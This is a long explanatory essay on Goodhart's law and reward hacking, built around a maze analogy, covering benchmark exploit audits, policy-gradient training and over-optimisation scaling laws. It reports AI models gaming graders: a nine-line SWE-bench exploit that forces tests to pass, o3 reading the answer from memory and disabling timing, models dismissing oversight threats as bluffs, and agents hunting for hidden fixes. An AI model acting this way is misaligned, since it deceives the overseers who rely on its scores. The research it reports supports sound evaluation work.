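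These checks come from their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is organised around two conditions. *Task validity* means a system can complete the task if and only if it has the skill. *Outcome validity* means the system gets credit if and only if it has completed the task. The loose panel breaks the first condition, since a mouse can reach the cheese without navigating. A sensor at the finish that a mouse could set off by shaking the wall would break the second. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. All ten had problems in how they reported results, such as leaving out the score of a trivial agent.

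### Asking a capable agent to look for exploits

The second check is to give a capable agent the test and ask it to get the highest score it can without doing the tasks. Reviews of transcripts can catch an exploit only after an agent has used it. To find exploits earlier, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent through a three-stage audit. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles anything the tested system could have altered. It then looks for eight types of flaw that the researchers had identified from past incidents. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it.

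The last stage is important because a score is easier to verify than a list of possible flaws. The exploit must also be one that a real system could use, so it has to go through the benchmark's normal starting procedure and use only the information and actions available to a tested model.

The researchers ran BenchJack on ten popular agent benchmarks, and it reported 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, it produced exploits that scored near-perfectly without solving any tasks. The exploit for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked by hand, was nine lines long. The benchmark runs a project's tests in the same environment as the agent's changes and accepts the results as reported. An agent can therefore add a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass.

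Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Those that affected every task caused most of the damage, and they usually came from a basic design choice, such as letting the agent and the grader share an environment or trusting output that the agent could alter. A designer with limited time should probably review these choices before checking individual tasks.

An audit of this kind shows which exploits are possible, but not how often systems use them. Other systems may have earned most of their scores on these benchmarks without exploits. But a system can find a weak point without setting out to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives agents tasks with exploitable grading, describes agents finding things like a benchmark script or a file of task data through normal exploration while they work. It would be unwise to leave a known exploit open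 because no agent has used it yet.

### Why the search is never complete

Zhu and colleagues had already checked SWE-bench Verified with their checklist in 2025. They concluded that agents had no access to the correct answers and that there were no vulnerabilities in how the benchmark was built. The nine-line exploit depends on the basic design of the grading, so it was probably available then too. The checklist was serious work aimed at exactly this sort of problem, and it found faults in most of the other benchmarks.

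A benchmark can remain exploitable after the exploits found by a search are patched. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, because BenchJack found new exploits on the others. Further rounds on the four better-designed benchmarks brought the share below 10 per cent, and on two of them to zero. A share of zero means only that BenchJack, with the particular agent it was using, could no longer find an exploit.

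Curtis had made a similar inference in 1931. When his rats stopped using the floor, he concluded that it offered nothing they could use. Only a new experiment, in which the rats had a reason to look harder, showed that he was wrong.

A search covers only the routes that the searcher thought of, but the optimiser isn't limited to those. Checklists are especially prone to this problem because people compile them from faults already found. The searcher may also be unable to perceive the route. Curtis admitted that if the rats were using sound, their hearing would have to be "completely incomprehensible to the human". A researcher who presses every panel with a thumb will find the one that swings, but may miss a gap at floor level that only a mouse would notice.

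A report that a search for exploits found nothing is hard to interpret without knowing who searched, with what tools and for how long. An afternoon's search by one person gives some reassurance about a test that a few mice will run once, but very little about a test that will guide fifty generations of breeding, or the training of an AI system that is better at finding exploits than that person. The measurer should keep a dated list of the routes already tried, and repeat the search whenever a more capable agent becomes available.

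## Why optimisation finds the shortcut instead of the skill

A search for weak points can always miss one, so the measurer needs to know what an optimiser will do with a weak point that nobody has fixed. In the maze, the optimiser will usually come to favour the loose panel if some runs go through it and the researcher keeps rewarding fast times.

### Breeding from the fastest mice

Suppose that mice leave offspring in proportion to their speed, and that the offspring run the maze exactly as their parents did. A navigator is 3 times as fast as a wanderer, and a panel-pusher is 10 times as fast. The next generation's shares are found by multiplying the current shares of wanderers, navigators and panel-pushers by 1, 3 and 10, then rescaling them to add up to 100 per cent. In the first round, shares of 90, 9 and 1 become 90, 27 and 10, which add up to 127, so navigators now make up 27/127 of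 the colony, or 21 per cent.

| Round | Wanderers | Navigators | Panel-pushers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 111.7 seconds |
| 1 | 71% | 21% | 8% | 94.5 seconds |
| 2 | 33% | 30% | 37% | 56.2 seconds |
| 3 | 7% | 18% | 75% | 24.4 seconds |
| 4 | 1% | 7% | 92% | 14.8 seconds |

The programme works for two rounds, and the share of navigators more than triples. Their share then falls, even though the average time keeps improving. The navigators haven't got worse, but a type of mouse increases its share only while it is faster than the colony's average. At the start, that average is 1.27 times a wanderer's speed. By round 2, the panel-pushers have raised it to 4.9 times, which is faster than the navigators, so their share shrinks in every later round.

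If the researcher had nailed the panel shut before the first round, the same breeding would have produced 89 per cent navigators by round 4. That colony would have been far more skilled than the actual one, but its average time of 49 seconds would have been a much worse score.

Starting with fewer panel-pushers also doesn't help much. With one in ten thousand mice instead of one in a hundred, panel-pushers would still outnumber navigators by round 6, compared with round 2 in the table. Real breeding is slower and messier than this because offspring don't copy their parents exactly, so the calculation is a guide to the direction of change but not its pace.

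The result depends on rewarding speed beyond the pass mark. If every mouse that passes breeds equally, navigators keep their nine-to-one lead over panel-pushers. Developers often train AI systems on a simple pass or fail. A shortcut can't score higher than an honest pass there, so if it wins, it is usually because it passes more often or is easier to find.

### One mouse learning by trial and error

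A single mouse can drift towards the panel in the same way over its own lifetime. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a family of learning rules called REINFORCE. One of them covers a learner with only two possible actions, which makes it a convenient model of the mouse. Let *p* be the chance that the mouse pushes the panel on a given run instead of taking the passages. After each run, *p* changes by

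α × r × (y − p)

where *r* is the reward, α is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning, and *y* is 1 if the mouse pushed the panel and 0 if it took the passages.

Suppose the mouse pushes the panel on one run in ten, α is 0.01, and the rewards match the relative speeds, 10 for the panel and 3 for the passages. One push raises *p* from 10 to 19 per cent, while one run through the passages lowers it only to 9.7 per cent. The average change in *p* per run is α × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (10 − 3), so *p* rises on average whenever the panel's reward is higher, whatever the reason.

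Individual mice can differ a lot from the average through luck, though. This rule strengthens any action that earns a reward, including running the passages, so a mouse that starts with a 1 per cent chance of pushing the panel becomes less likely to try it with every successful run. With these numbers, about seven such mice in ten would never push the panel. A breeding programme needs only one mouse in the colony to use the panel, but a mouse learning alone has to come across it before its habits set. If it comes across the panel first, each reward for pushing it makes the mouse less likely to run the passages.

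### The same rule in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives a reward, and has its parameters adjusted by a training program. The parameters are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a large model has billions of them. Many of the methods now used on language models are *policy-gradient* methods, which descend from Williams's rule. In its basic form, the update after one run is

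Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δθ | The change to the parameters, θ |
| α | The learning rate, which sets the size of the change |
| R | The reward for the run, a single number |
| b | The baseline, roughly the reward to expect from a run like this |
| πθ(aₜ \| sₜ) | The probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s* at step *t* |
| ∇θ log πθ(aₜ \| sₜ) | The direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely |
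| Σₜ | The sum over all the steps of the run |

If a run earned more reward than the baseline, training makes everything the system did on that run a little more likely, and if it earned less, a little less likely.

The formula uses a run's actions only to work out which way to move the parameters. Whether those actions become more or less likely depends entirely on R − b. If one run passes a programming task by fixing the fault and another by overwriting the test, both have the same R, and the program reinforces them equally. How a run earns its reward matters only if it changes R, as it would if the researcher gave no reward for runs through a wall.

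Williams proved that, on average, these updates never push the parameters in a direction that lowers the expected reward. That is a good reason to use them, but the proof applies equally to reward earned by a shortcut.

One common training method reinforces a shortcut most strongly when honest attempts at the same task fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes this method, in which the system makes several attempts at a task and each attempt's reward is compared with a baseline, the average reward of the others. Suppose a system makes eight attempts at a hard programming task. Seven are honest and fail, and one overwrites the test and passes. The passing attempt has a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, so training reinforces it at full strength. Each honest attempt has a reward of 0 and a baseline of 1/7, so training makes it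 slightly less likely.

If the task is easier and six of the seven honest attempts pass, the attempt that overwrites the test still passes, but its R − b drops from 1 to 1/7, the same as for each honest pass. If all eight attempts pass, R − b is zero for all of them and the system learns nothing from them. So training reinforces a shortcut most on tasks where honest attempts usually fail.

Some methods use a learned prediction of the reward to assign different amounts of credit to different steps. This makes learning more precise, but these methods still predict the same reward.

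The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training a system on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress round it. By trial and error, and without any concept of a boat race, the system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) later explained that rewarding targets along the way had changed the best strategy from finishing the race to going in circles.

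### A system that reasons about its score

A system that can plan can find the shortcut without trying it first. It can read the scoring rule, work out what each plan would score and choose one before acting. It can also consider how a plan would earn its score, which neither selective breeding nor the policy-gradient formula does. Whether it then avoids the shortcut depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

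METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used exploits of this kind. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer had already calculated the right answer to check the result against. The program o3 wrote searched the running software's memory for that answer and returned it, and also disabled a step that the scorer needed for accurate timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

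The boat's system could not have answered that question, and METR draws the same contrast. Older reward hacking could be explained by a system not knowing what its designers wanted. That explanation doesn't fit o3 here, although on some other tasks the model reliably judged its exploits acceptable. On the one task where METR tried telling it not to cheat, with 20 runs for each wording, the instruction made almost no difference. METR acknowledges that models may have seen the tests as puzzles in which unusual solutions were welcome.

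o3 received no reward during these tests, so it can't have been learning the exploits there. METR's explanation is that it had learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the habit over. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 essay, offers two reasons for the change since the days of the boat. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, which can teach persistence and attention to how a task is graded. Models are also simply more capable, and many of the recent exploits would have been too difficult for models from before 2024.

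*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives some evidence for the first reason. The researchers gave a model instructions and a hint that a different answer, an odd number, would earn the reward. They compared versions of the model from early and late in training aimed at capabilities. The late version followed the hint more often, even when the prompt described doing so as misaligned. It followed the hint less often when told that humans would review its reasoning, but it sometimes reasoned its way to the conclusion that this threat was a bluff.

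The model ignored the hint planted in its prompt when the researchers labelled the number a "cost" or a "loss" instead of a reward, so it wasn't just responding to anything conspicuous that it might reasonably take to be the point of the exercise. The released version of o3, which had apparently also had safety training, followed the hint less often than the late version did.

### What makes a shortcut cheap

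A mouse that pushes the panel has less to learn, because it only needs to know one spot on a wall, not the whole layout of the maze. It also takes fewer steps and spends less effort on each run. These advantages matter most when the shortcut and the skill earn the same score, because the optimiser will tend to settle on whichever it reaches first.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much reasoning a model needs to earn its reward. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems in which the correct answer also appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's identification number. They then cut the models' written reasoning short at various points and made them answer at once. Models that had learned the shortcut could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while models trained without it needed nearly all of theirs.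 The models using the shortcut still wrote out plausible working, so the length of their reasoning did not reveal it. In a programming version, the scorer also accepted any solution containing the word "else", and the smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted these shortcuts and chose hard problems, so it isn't surprising that the shortcuts were easier. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a more natural test in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted small grid-based games, designed in 2017 to study AI safety, into text that language models can play. Each game has an *observed reward*, the score, and some also have a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designers wanted.

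One game is a boat race much like CoastRunners. The agent is meant to complete laps and gets points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also get points by stepping on and off a single arrow. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of four sizes on the observed reward, and all of them settled into stepping back and forth. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. A much larger model with no training on the game completed laps and earned an observed reward of about 24 and a hidden reward of 48.

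The two strategies therefore scored about the same, and the models learned the shortcut because it was easier to find. It took only two moves, whereas a lap takes a long series of correct ones. Once the training program had reinforced the back-and-forth, the models never tried a full lap, so there was nothing better to reinforce. For the same reason, giving credit step by step didn't help in the two other games where the researchers tried it. In one of those games, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.

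In a third game, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water and drown. They lost a point for every step, so a quick death scored better than a long, unsuccessful search for the goal.

Çağatan and Zhao also report reward hacking by leading models that hadn't been trained on these games. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, for example, fell into the same back-and-forth in the boat race. This evidence is weaker. The prompts didn't mention any goal, and when the researchers told one model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. In another game, the models took a short path through a penalised square whether or not a supervisor was there to apply the penalty, which looks more like heading straight for the exit than exploiting the supervisor's absence. And although the models hadn't been trained on these games, they had probably had plenty of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

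A shortcut only has to be easier than honest success, and for a capable system facing a very hard task, even an elaborate exploit can be the easier option. o3's search through the computer's memory took considerable skill. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the late version of the model worked through a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable.

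### Effort moves to whatever pays

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when workers can choose where to put their effort. They start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills and drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

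In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks. Call the effort on the first task t₁ and on the second t₂, and let C be the cost of that effort to the worker. The employer pays a rate α₁ for each unit of measured performance on the first task and α₂ on the second. (These have nothing to do with the learning rate.) A worker who does some of both will adjust the effort until, for each task, the rate of pay equals the cost of a little more effort:

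α₁ = ∂C/∂t₁ and α₂ = ∂C/∂t₂

Now suppose the cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, as it would if an hour's work were equally tiring on either task. The two right-hand sides are then always equal, so the worker will do both tasks only if both pay the same. If the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and the worker will put no effort into it if the first task has any positive rate.

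Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even when the other task is easy to measure. This assumes that people will do some work without extra pay and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. If they wouldn't work without extra pay, a fixed wage would buy no work.

The conclusion also changes if effort on one task makes the other easier. Rewarding the measured task then encourages the unmeasured one too, so the employer should pay more for the measured task. It therefore helps to ask of any score whether working to raise it makes the intended skill easier or harder to acquire. Practising in the maze's passages might well help a mouse in other mazes, but practising on the panel wouldn't.

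Teaching basic skills has some value, but the loose panel is closer to another case the model allows for, in which a worker can raise the measured figure by doing something useless to the employer, such as manipulating the accounts. The paper mentions a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

The model assumes that the worker knows what the employer is measuring, so it fits a system that reasons about its score better than it fits a mouse. It also leaves out honesty. METR paid people more for better scores on its tasks, but knows of only one who used the kind of exploit that o3 did. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and used them on rare occasions.

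### Are hard tasks gamed more often?

Both the policy-gradient formula and the incentive model predict that shortcuts will be most common where honest success is hardest. Results from 2025 hint at this. o3 tried to cheat in 0.7 per cent of runs on one of METR's sets of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another, which may have been harder. But o3 also had access to the whole scoring program on the second set, which could also explain the difference.

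A more direct test came in November 2026, when Gui (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026) gave eight AI models 20 tasks from three large software projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each model attempted each task three times, with the same tools and instructions. A ninth model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline. The tasks came from a private collection, so the models could not have seen them in public benchmarks.

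Each task was to fix a fault or make a small change that the project's own developers had made long ago. Gui removed all later versions from the project's stored history and blocked internet access, so there was no answer to find. The study therefore counts attempts to recover the answer: looking for later versions of the code, inspecting the raw storage beneath the project's history, and searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy or the hidden tests. It does not count routine browsing of the history or a model's memory of the real fix.

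Nearly every model attempted such shortcuts, and the attempts were concentrated on the harder tasks. Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied when a model repeated a task, reasoning that a task the model solves only some of the time is at the edge of its ability.

| Task | Standard deviation of reward | Models that tried to recover the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an email address in a Linux copyright notice | 0.642 | 0 of 8 |
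| Let users set the location of a code-formatting tool | 0.698 | 2 of 8 |
| Fix a logic error in a video encoder | 0.796 | 3 of 8 |
| Fix how a video decoder marks blocks of a picture | 0.845 | 6 of 8 |
| Stop a compiler producing unneeded debugging sections | 1.025 | 7 of 8 |

The order of events within a run also fits the prediction. Models typically made an honest attempt first and started searching the history when that stalled.

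The study used only twenty tasks, and its measure of difficulty can't separate tasks that a model always fails from tasks it always solves, because results vary equally little on both. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when honest success is out of reach. Hard tasks also tend to take longer, which gives the models more time to look around. The models could read files but not edit them or test a fix, which may have made honest work harder than usual. Some of the searches may have been innocent. For example, Gui accepts that on one task, about a software build failure, queries about installed packages were ordinary engineering.

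Gui argues that the behaviour is a learned shortcut and not a sign of intelligence. Developers often build training tasks by copying a whole software project and resetting it to an earlier date. If they are careless, the later fix stays in the stored history, and a model that finds it earns the full reward. A model trained on many such tasks would learn to look there, and might keep looking even when the history contained no fix.

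Differences between models support this. Claude Opus 4.8 faced the same tasks, and its only suspicious action was one of those package queries, although people had reported earlier Claude models looking up future fixes. So difficulty alone doesn't make a capable model search for the answer. Çağatan and Zhao's results also support this, since their small models showed no gap between observed and hidden reward until training on the flawed reward produced one.

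But Gui didn't train any models or examine their training data, so the source of the habit is an inference. A learned habit also doesn't rule out intelligence. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that people who build benchmarks often return a project to an earlier version, and that the fix might still be in the source the project was copied from. It then checked several places where the fix might be. Even if training taught it to look, it needed some understanding of its situation to decide where.

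A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one on tasks that leak the answer and the other on tasks that don't, and then give both the same hard problems. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to think that training largely determines whether a model looks for shortcuts, and that the difficulty of the task affects when it does so. If so, strong systems are harder to compare, because the hard tasks that best distinguish them are also the ones they are most likely to game.

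## How the gap between score and skill grows

A flawed score can still be useful if the optimisation isn't too strong. To judge how much optimisation is too much, the measurer needs to know how score and skill diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

| Mechanism | What happens | Maze case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses error | The fastest of a hundred equally skilled mice guessed right at several junctions and will probably be slower tomorrow |
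| Extremal | The best scores lie outside the range where score and goal went together | Most mice differ in time because of wrong turns, but the very fastest make none and differ only in leg speed |
| Causal | The measurer acts on the score, or on something connected to it, and breaks the link with the goal | The researcher gives every mouse a stimulant, and times fall although no mouse navigates better |
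| Adversarial | Someone with different aims acts on the score | A supplier, paid for each fast mouse, teaches the mice the turns of this maze |

The regressional kind affects every inexact measure. The causal kind can occur even when the measurer understands the system perfectly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind.

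When the researcher breeds from the fastest mice, the loose panel is best described as a case of extremal Goodhart. Nobody tampers with the maze, but selection moves the colony towards times of 12 seconds. Among mice with ordinary times, a faster mouse is usually a better navigator, but every mouse that finishes in 12 seconds has come through the loose panel.

The label is less clear if a single mouse learns to push the panel for food. The mouse has its own aim, the cheese, and reaches it by moving something the researcher assumed was fixed. This resembles the *cobra effect*, a form of adversarial failure named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Unlike the breeders, who knew about the reward, the mouse doesn't know it is being timed. One could even call the panel a regressional failure, by treating the time it saves as part of the score's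 error. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the four kinds often occur together.

Whether the advantage will last matters more to the measurer. A lucky mouse tends to slow down on its second run, so averaging several runs reduces the error due to luck. The mouse that pushes the panel takes 12 seconds every time, so averaging doesn't reduce the error due to its shortcut.

### Score as goal plus error

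A simple model shows how quickly the gap grows. Let

score = goal + error

where the goal is what the measurer cares about and higher scores are better. (For the mice, think of speed instead of time.) Suppose that goal and error are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected goal of a candidate with a particular score:

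expected goal = score × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The expected goal is the same fraction of the score however high the score is. If goal and error have equal variances, that fraction is one half.

If we choose the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, and scores are normally distributed, the winner's score will be, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Measured in standard deviations of the goal, the score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The winner's expected score is therefore 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, and its expected goal is half of that, about 2.3.

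| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's goal | Goal if the measurer could choose on it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between the winner's score and its goal value triples from the first row to the last, but the goal value keeps rising too. A measurer who takes the winning score at face value will get less than they expected, but would still do better by choosing from more candidates. In this model, no amount of selection makes the proxy harmful.

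Selection makes the score less useful for comparing the top scorers with each other, even though they are still a very good group. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, although extremely slowly, as the measurer becomes more selective. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this the "benign" form of the law. They find that it also holds when a normal goal and a normal error are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error.

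### When the error has a heavier tail

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution they become rare very quickly, and a value at least five standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 3.5 million draws. A *power-law* distribution has a much heavier tail. Doubling the size of a large value only divides its frequency by a fixed number, so enormous values are uncommon but not surprising.

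A very high score can come from a high true value on the goal, a large error, or some of each. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, one huge error is the most likely explanation, and the candidate may be ordinary on the goal itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several combinations of goal and error distributions.

| Goal | Error | Expected goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
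| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential (a moderate tail) | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal's | Keeps rising, and the score becomes an excellent guide |
| Unlimited on the bad side | Heaviest tail for the worst candidates | Can fall without limit |

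A numerical example helps to explain the third row, which is the surprising one. Suppose that goals lie between 0 and 1, and that the chance of an error larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^2.5. To score at least 10, a candidate with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9, while a candidate with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10. The better candidate is about 30 per cent more likely to succeed. To score at least 100, they need errors of at least 99 and 100, and the better candidate's advantage is only 2.5 per cent, so the goal has less effect on who passes as the threshold rises.

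Among candidates who pass, worse ones can even score higher on average. With this error, passing candidates who needed an error of at least *x* exceed it by an average of two-thirds of *x*. At a threshold of 10, candidates with a goal of 1 need an error of at least 9, so their error averages 9 + 6 = 15 and their score averages 16. Candidates with a goal of 0 average 16.7. This is why El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a negative correlation between score and goal at the top. They call this a *strong* Goodhart effect, as opposed to a *weak* one, in which further optimisation is merely useless.

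They also offer a rough guide to how selective a measurer can safely be when the error follows a power law. If the correlation between score and goal across all candidates is ρ, it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.99 would be excellent for almost any real test, but by this guide the measurer shouldn't keep fewer than the top 14 per cent. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal instead, they estimate that a measurer with a correlation of 0.99 could keep as few as about one candidate in 50 billion. So a measurer can't work out how selective to be from the correlation alone.

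El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much its recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between the designers' measure and the true goal was 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 but achieved only 986 on the goal, while the best version for that goal achieved 56,539.

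The loose panel behaves like a heavy-tailed error, adding nothing to the scores of 99 mice in 100 and an enormous amount to the score of the other one. A researcher who watches 50 mice chosen at random has a 60 per cent chance of seeing none that push the panel. Watching the fastest few works much better, because large errors are concentrated among the top scores.

It's hard to know which kind of tail real scores have. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two publicly available *reward models*. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its predictions then serve as the reward for training a language model. Across tens of thousands of pieces of text, the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one result on random text was ambiguous. Searching for text that would get an extreme score produced only small gains.

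This is mildly reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues measured the scores, not the errors, and they expect real errors to depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of such dependence in which large errors tend to occur when the goal's value is low, and selecting on the score drives that value to its minimum. Among the heavy-tailed errors they considered, the lighter-tailed ones made the value fall faster. A measurer would therefore need to know how errors relate to the goal as well as how large they can get.

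### Why training can make a system worse

Training changes one system step by step, unlike selection, which chooses among existing candidates. The system's true performance can rise and then fall during training even if the score contains no random error. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this in simulated environments, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated worlds, that were small enough for them to calculate the true reward exactly.

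*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* rescales the true reward so that the worst possible *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) earns 0 and the best earns 1. It then optimises a proxy with increasing pressure. It measures the damage by the *normalised drop height*, which is the highest true reward reached along the way minus the true reward at full pressure. A system that peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5 has a drop of 0.3.

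Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments that produced 30,400 data points, and true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. They made their proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, random one, so this figure doesn't estimate how often proxies fail in practice. The other experiments weren't all successes either, since a system can level off far below the best true reward without ever dropping.

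One explanation for the growing gap is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. Optimising a proxy means moving as far as possible in the proxy's direction without leaving the solid.

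Suppose the true reward's direction is 60 degrees to the left of the proxy's. At first, each step in the proxy's direction gains half a step of true reward, because cos 60° = 0.5. Then the path reaches a face and has to slide along it. If the face turns the path 40 degrees to the right, each step still gains 0.77 of a step of proxy reward (cos 40°). But the path is now 100 degrees away from the true reward's direction, so each step loses 0.17 of a step of true reward (cos 100° = −0.17).

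Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk that the true reward will drop increases with optimisation pressure. The risk is lower when the angle between proxy and true reward is small. A rough equivalent in the maze is a mouse that at first gets faster by learning to navigate. Once it makes no more wrong turns, it has to gain speed in some other way, possibly at the expense of the habits that would help it in a new maze.

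This leads to a rule for when to stop training. The measurer sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when the proxy gain per step falls below sin θ. The proxy is scaled so that a step straight in its direction gains 1. If θ is 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87, so training in the example would stop at the face, where the gain falls to 0.77.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it stops training as soon as any true reward within the limit might fall, even if most would still rise. As a result, it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also offers no protection if the true angle is larger than the measurer thought. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, though this may be expensive.

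### Measurements on learned reward models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall in language models come from experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2022. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against those proxies.

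They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method moved the model's answers from its original ones by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score, R, closely followed two formulas:

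best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial benefit of optimising, β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it, and both vary by method. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

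If the errors were normal and independent, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, so these curves must come from a different error distribution or some other mechanism. Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Penalising moves away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early.

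The divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. A limit that is safe for one method may be much too strict or too loose for the other.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

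The largest revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the divergence that the optimiser is allowed.

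The reasoning is similar to that in the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000. The expected best of *N* normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log N). An allowance of *K* is enough to pick the best of about *e*^K answers, which gives a gain of about √(2K). But *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and in the model the proxy gives no information about any others. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, extra optimisation selects among answers that the proxy doesn't distinguish, so it brings no benefit and may do harm.

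Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the gold model's choices were noise-free, the rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. It fit the data clearly better than rules in which the gain grows in proportion to *M* or √*M*. For the smallest proxy, they couldn't distinguish the rule from plain log *M*.

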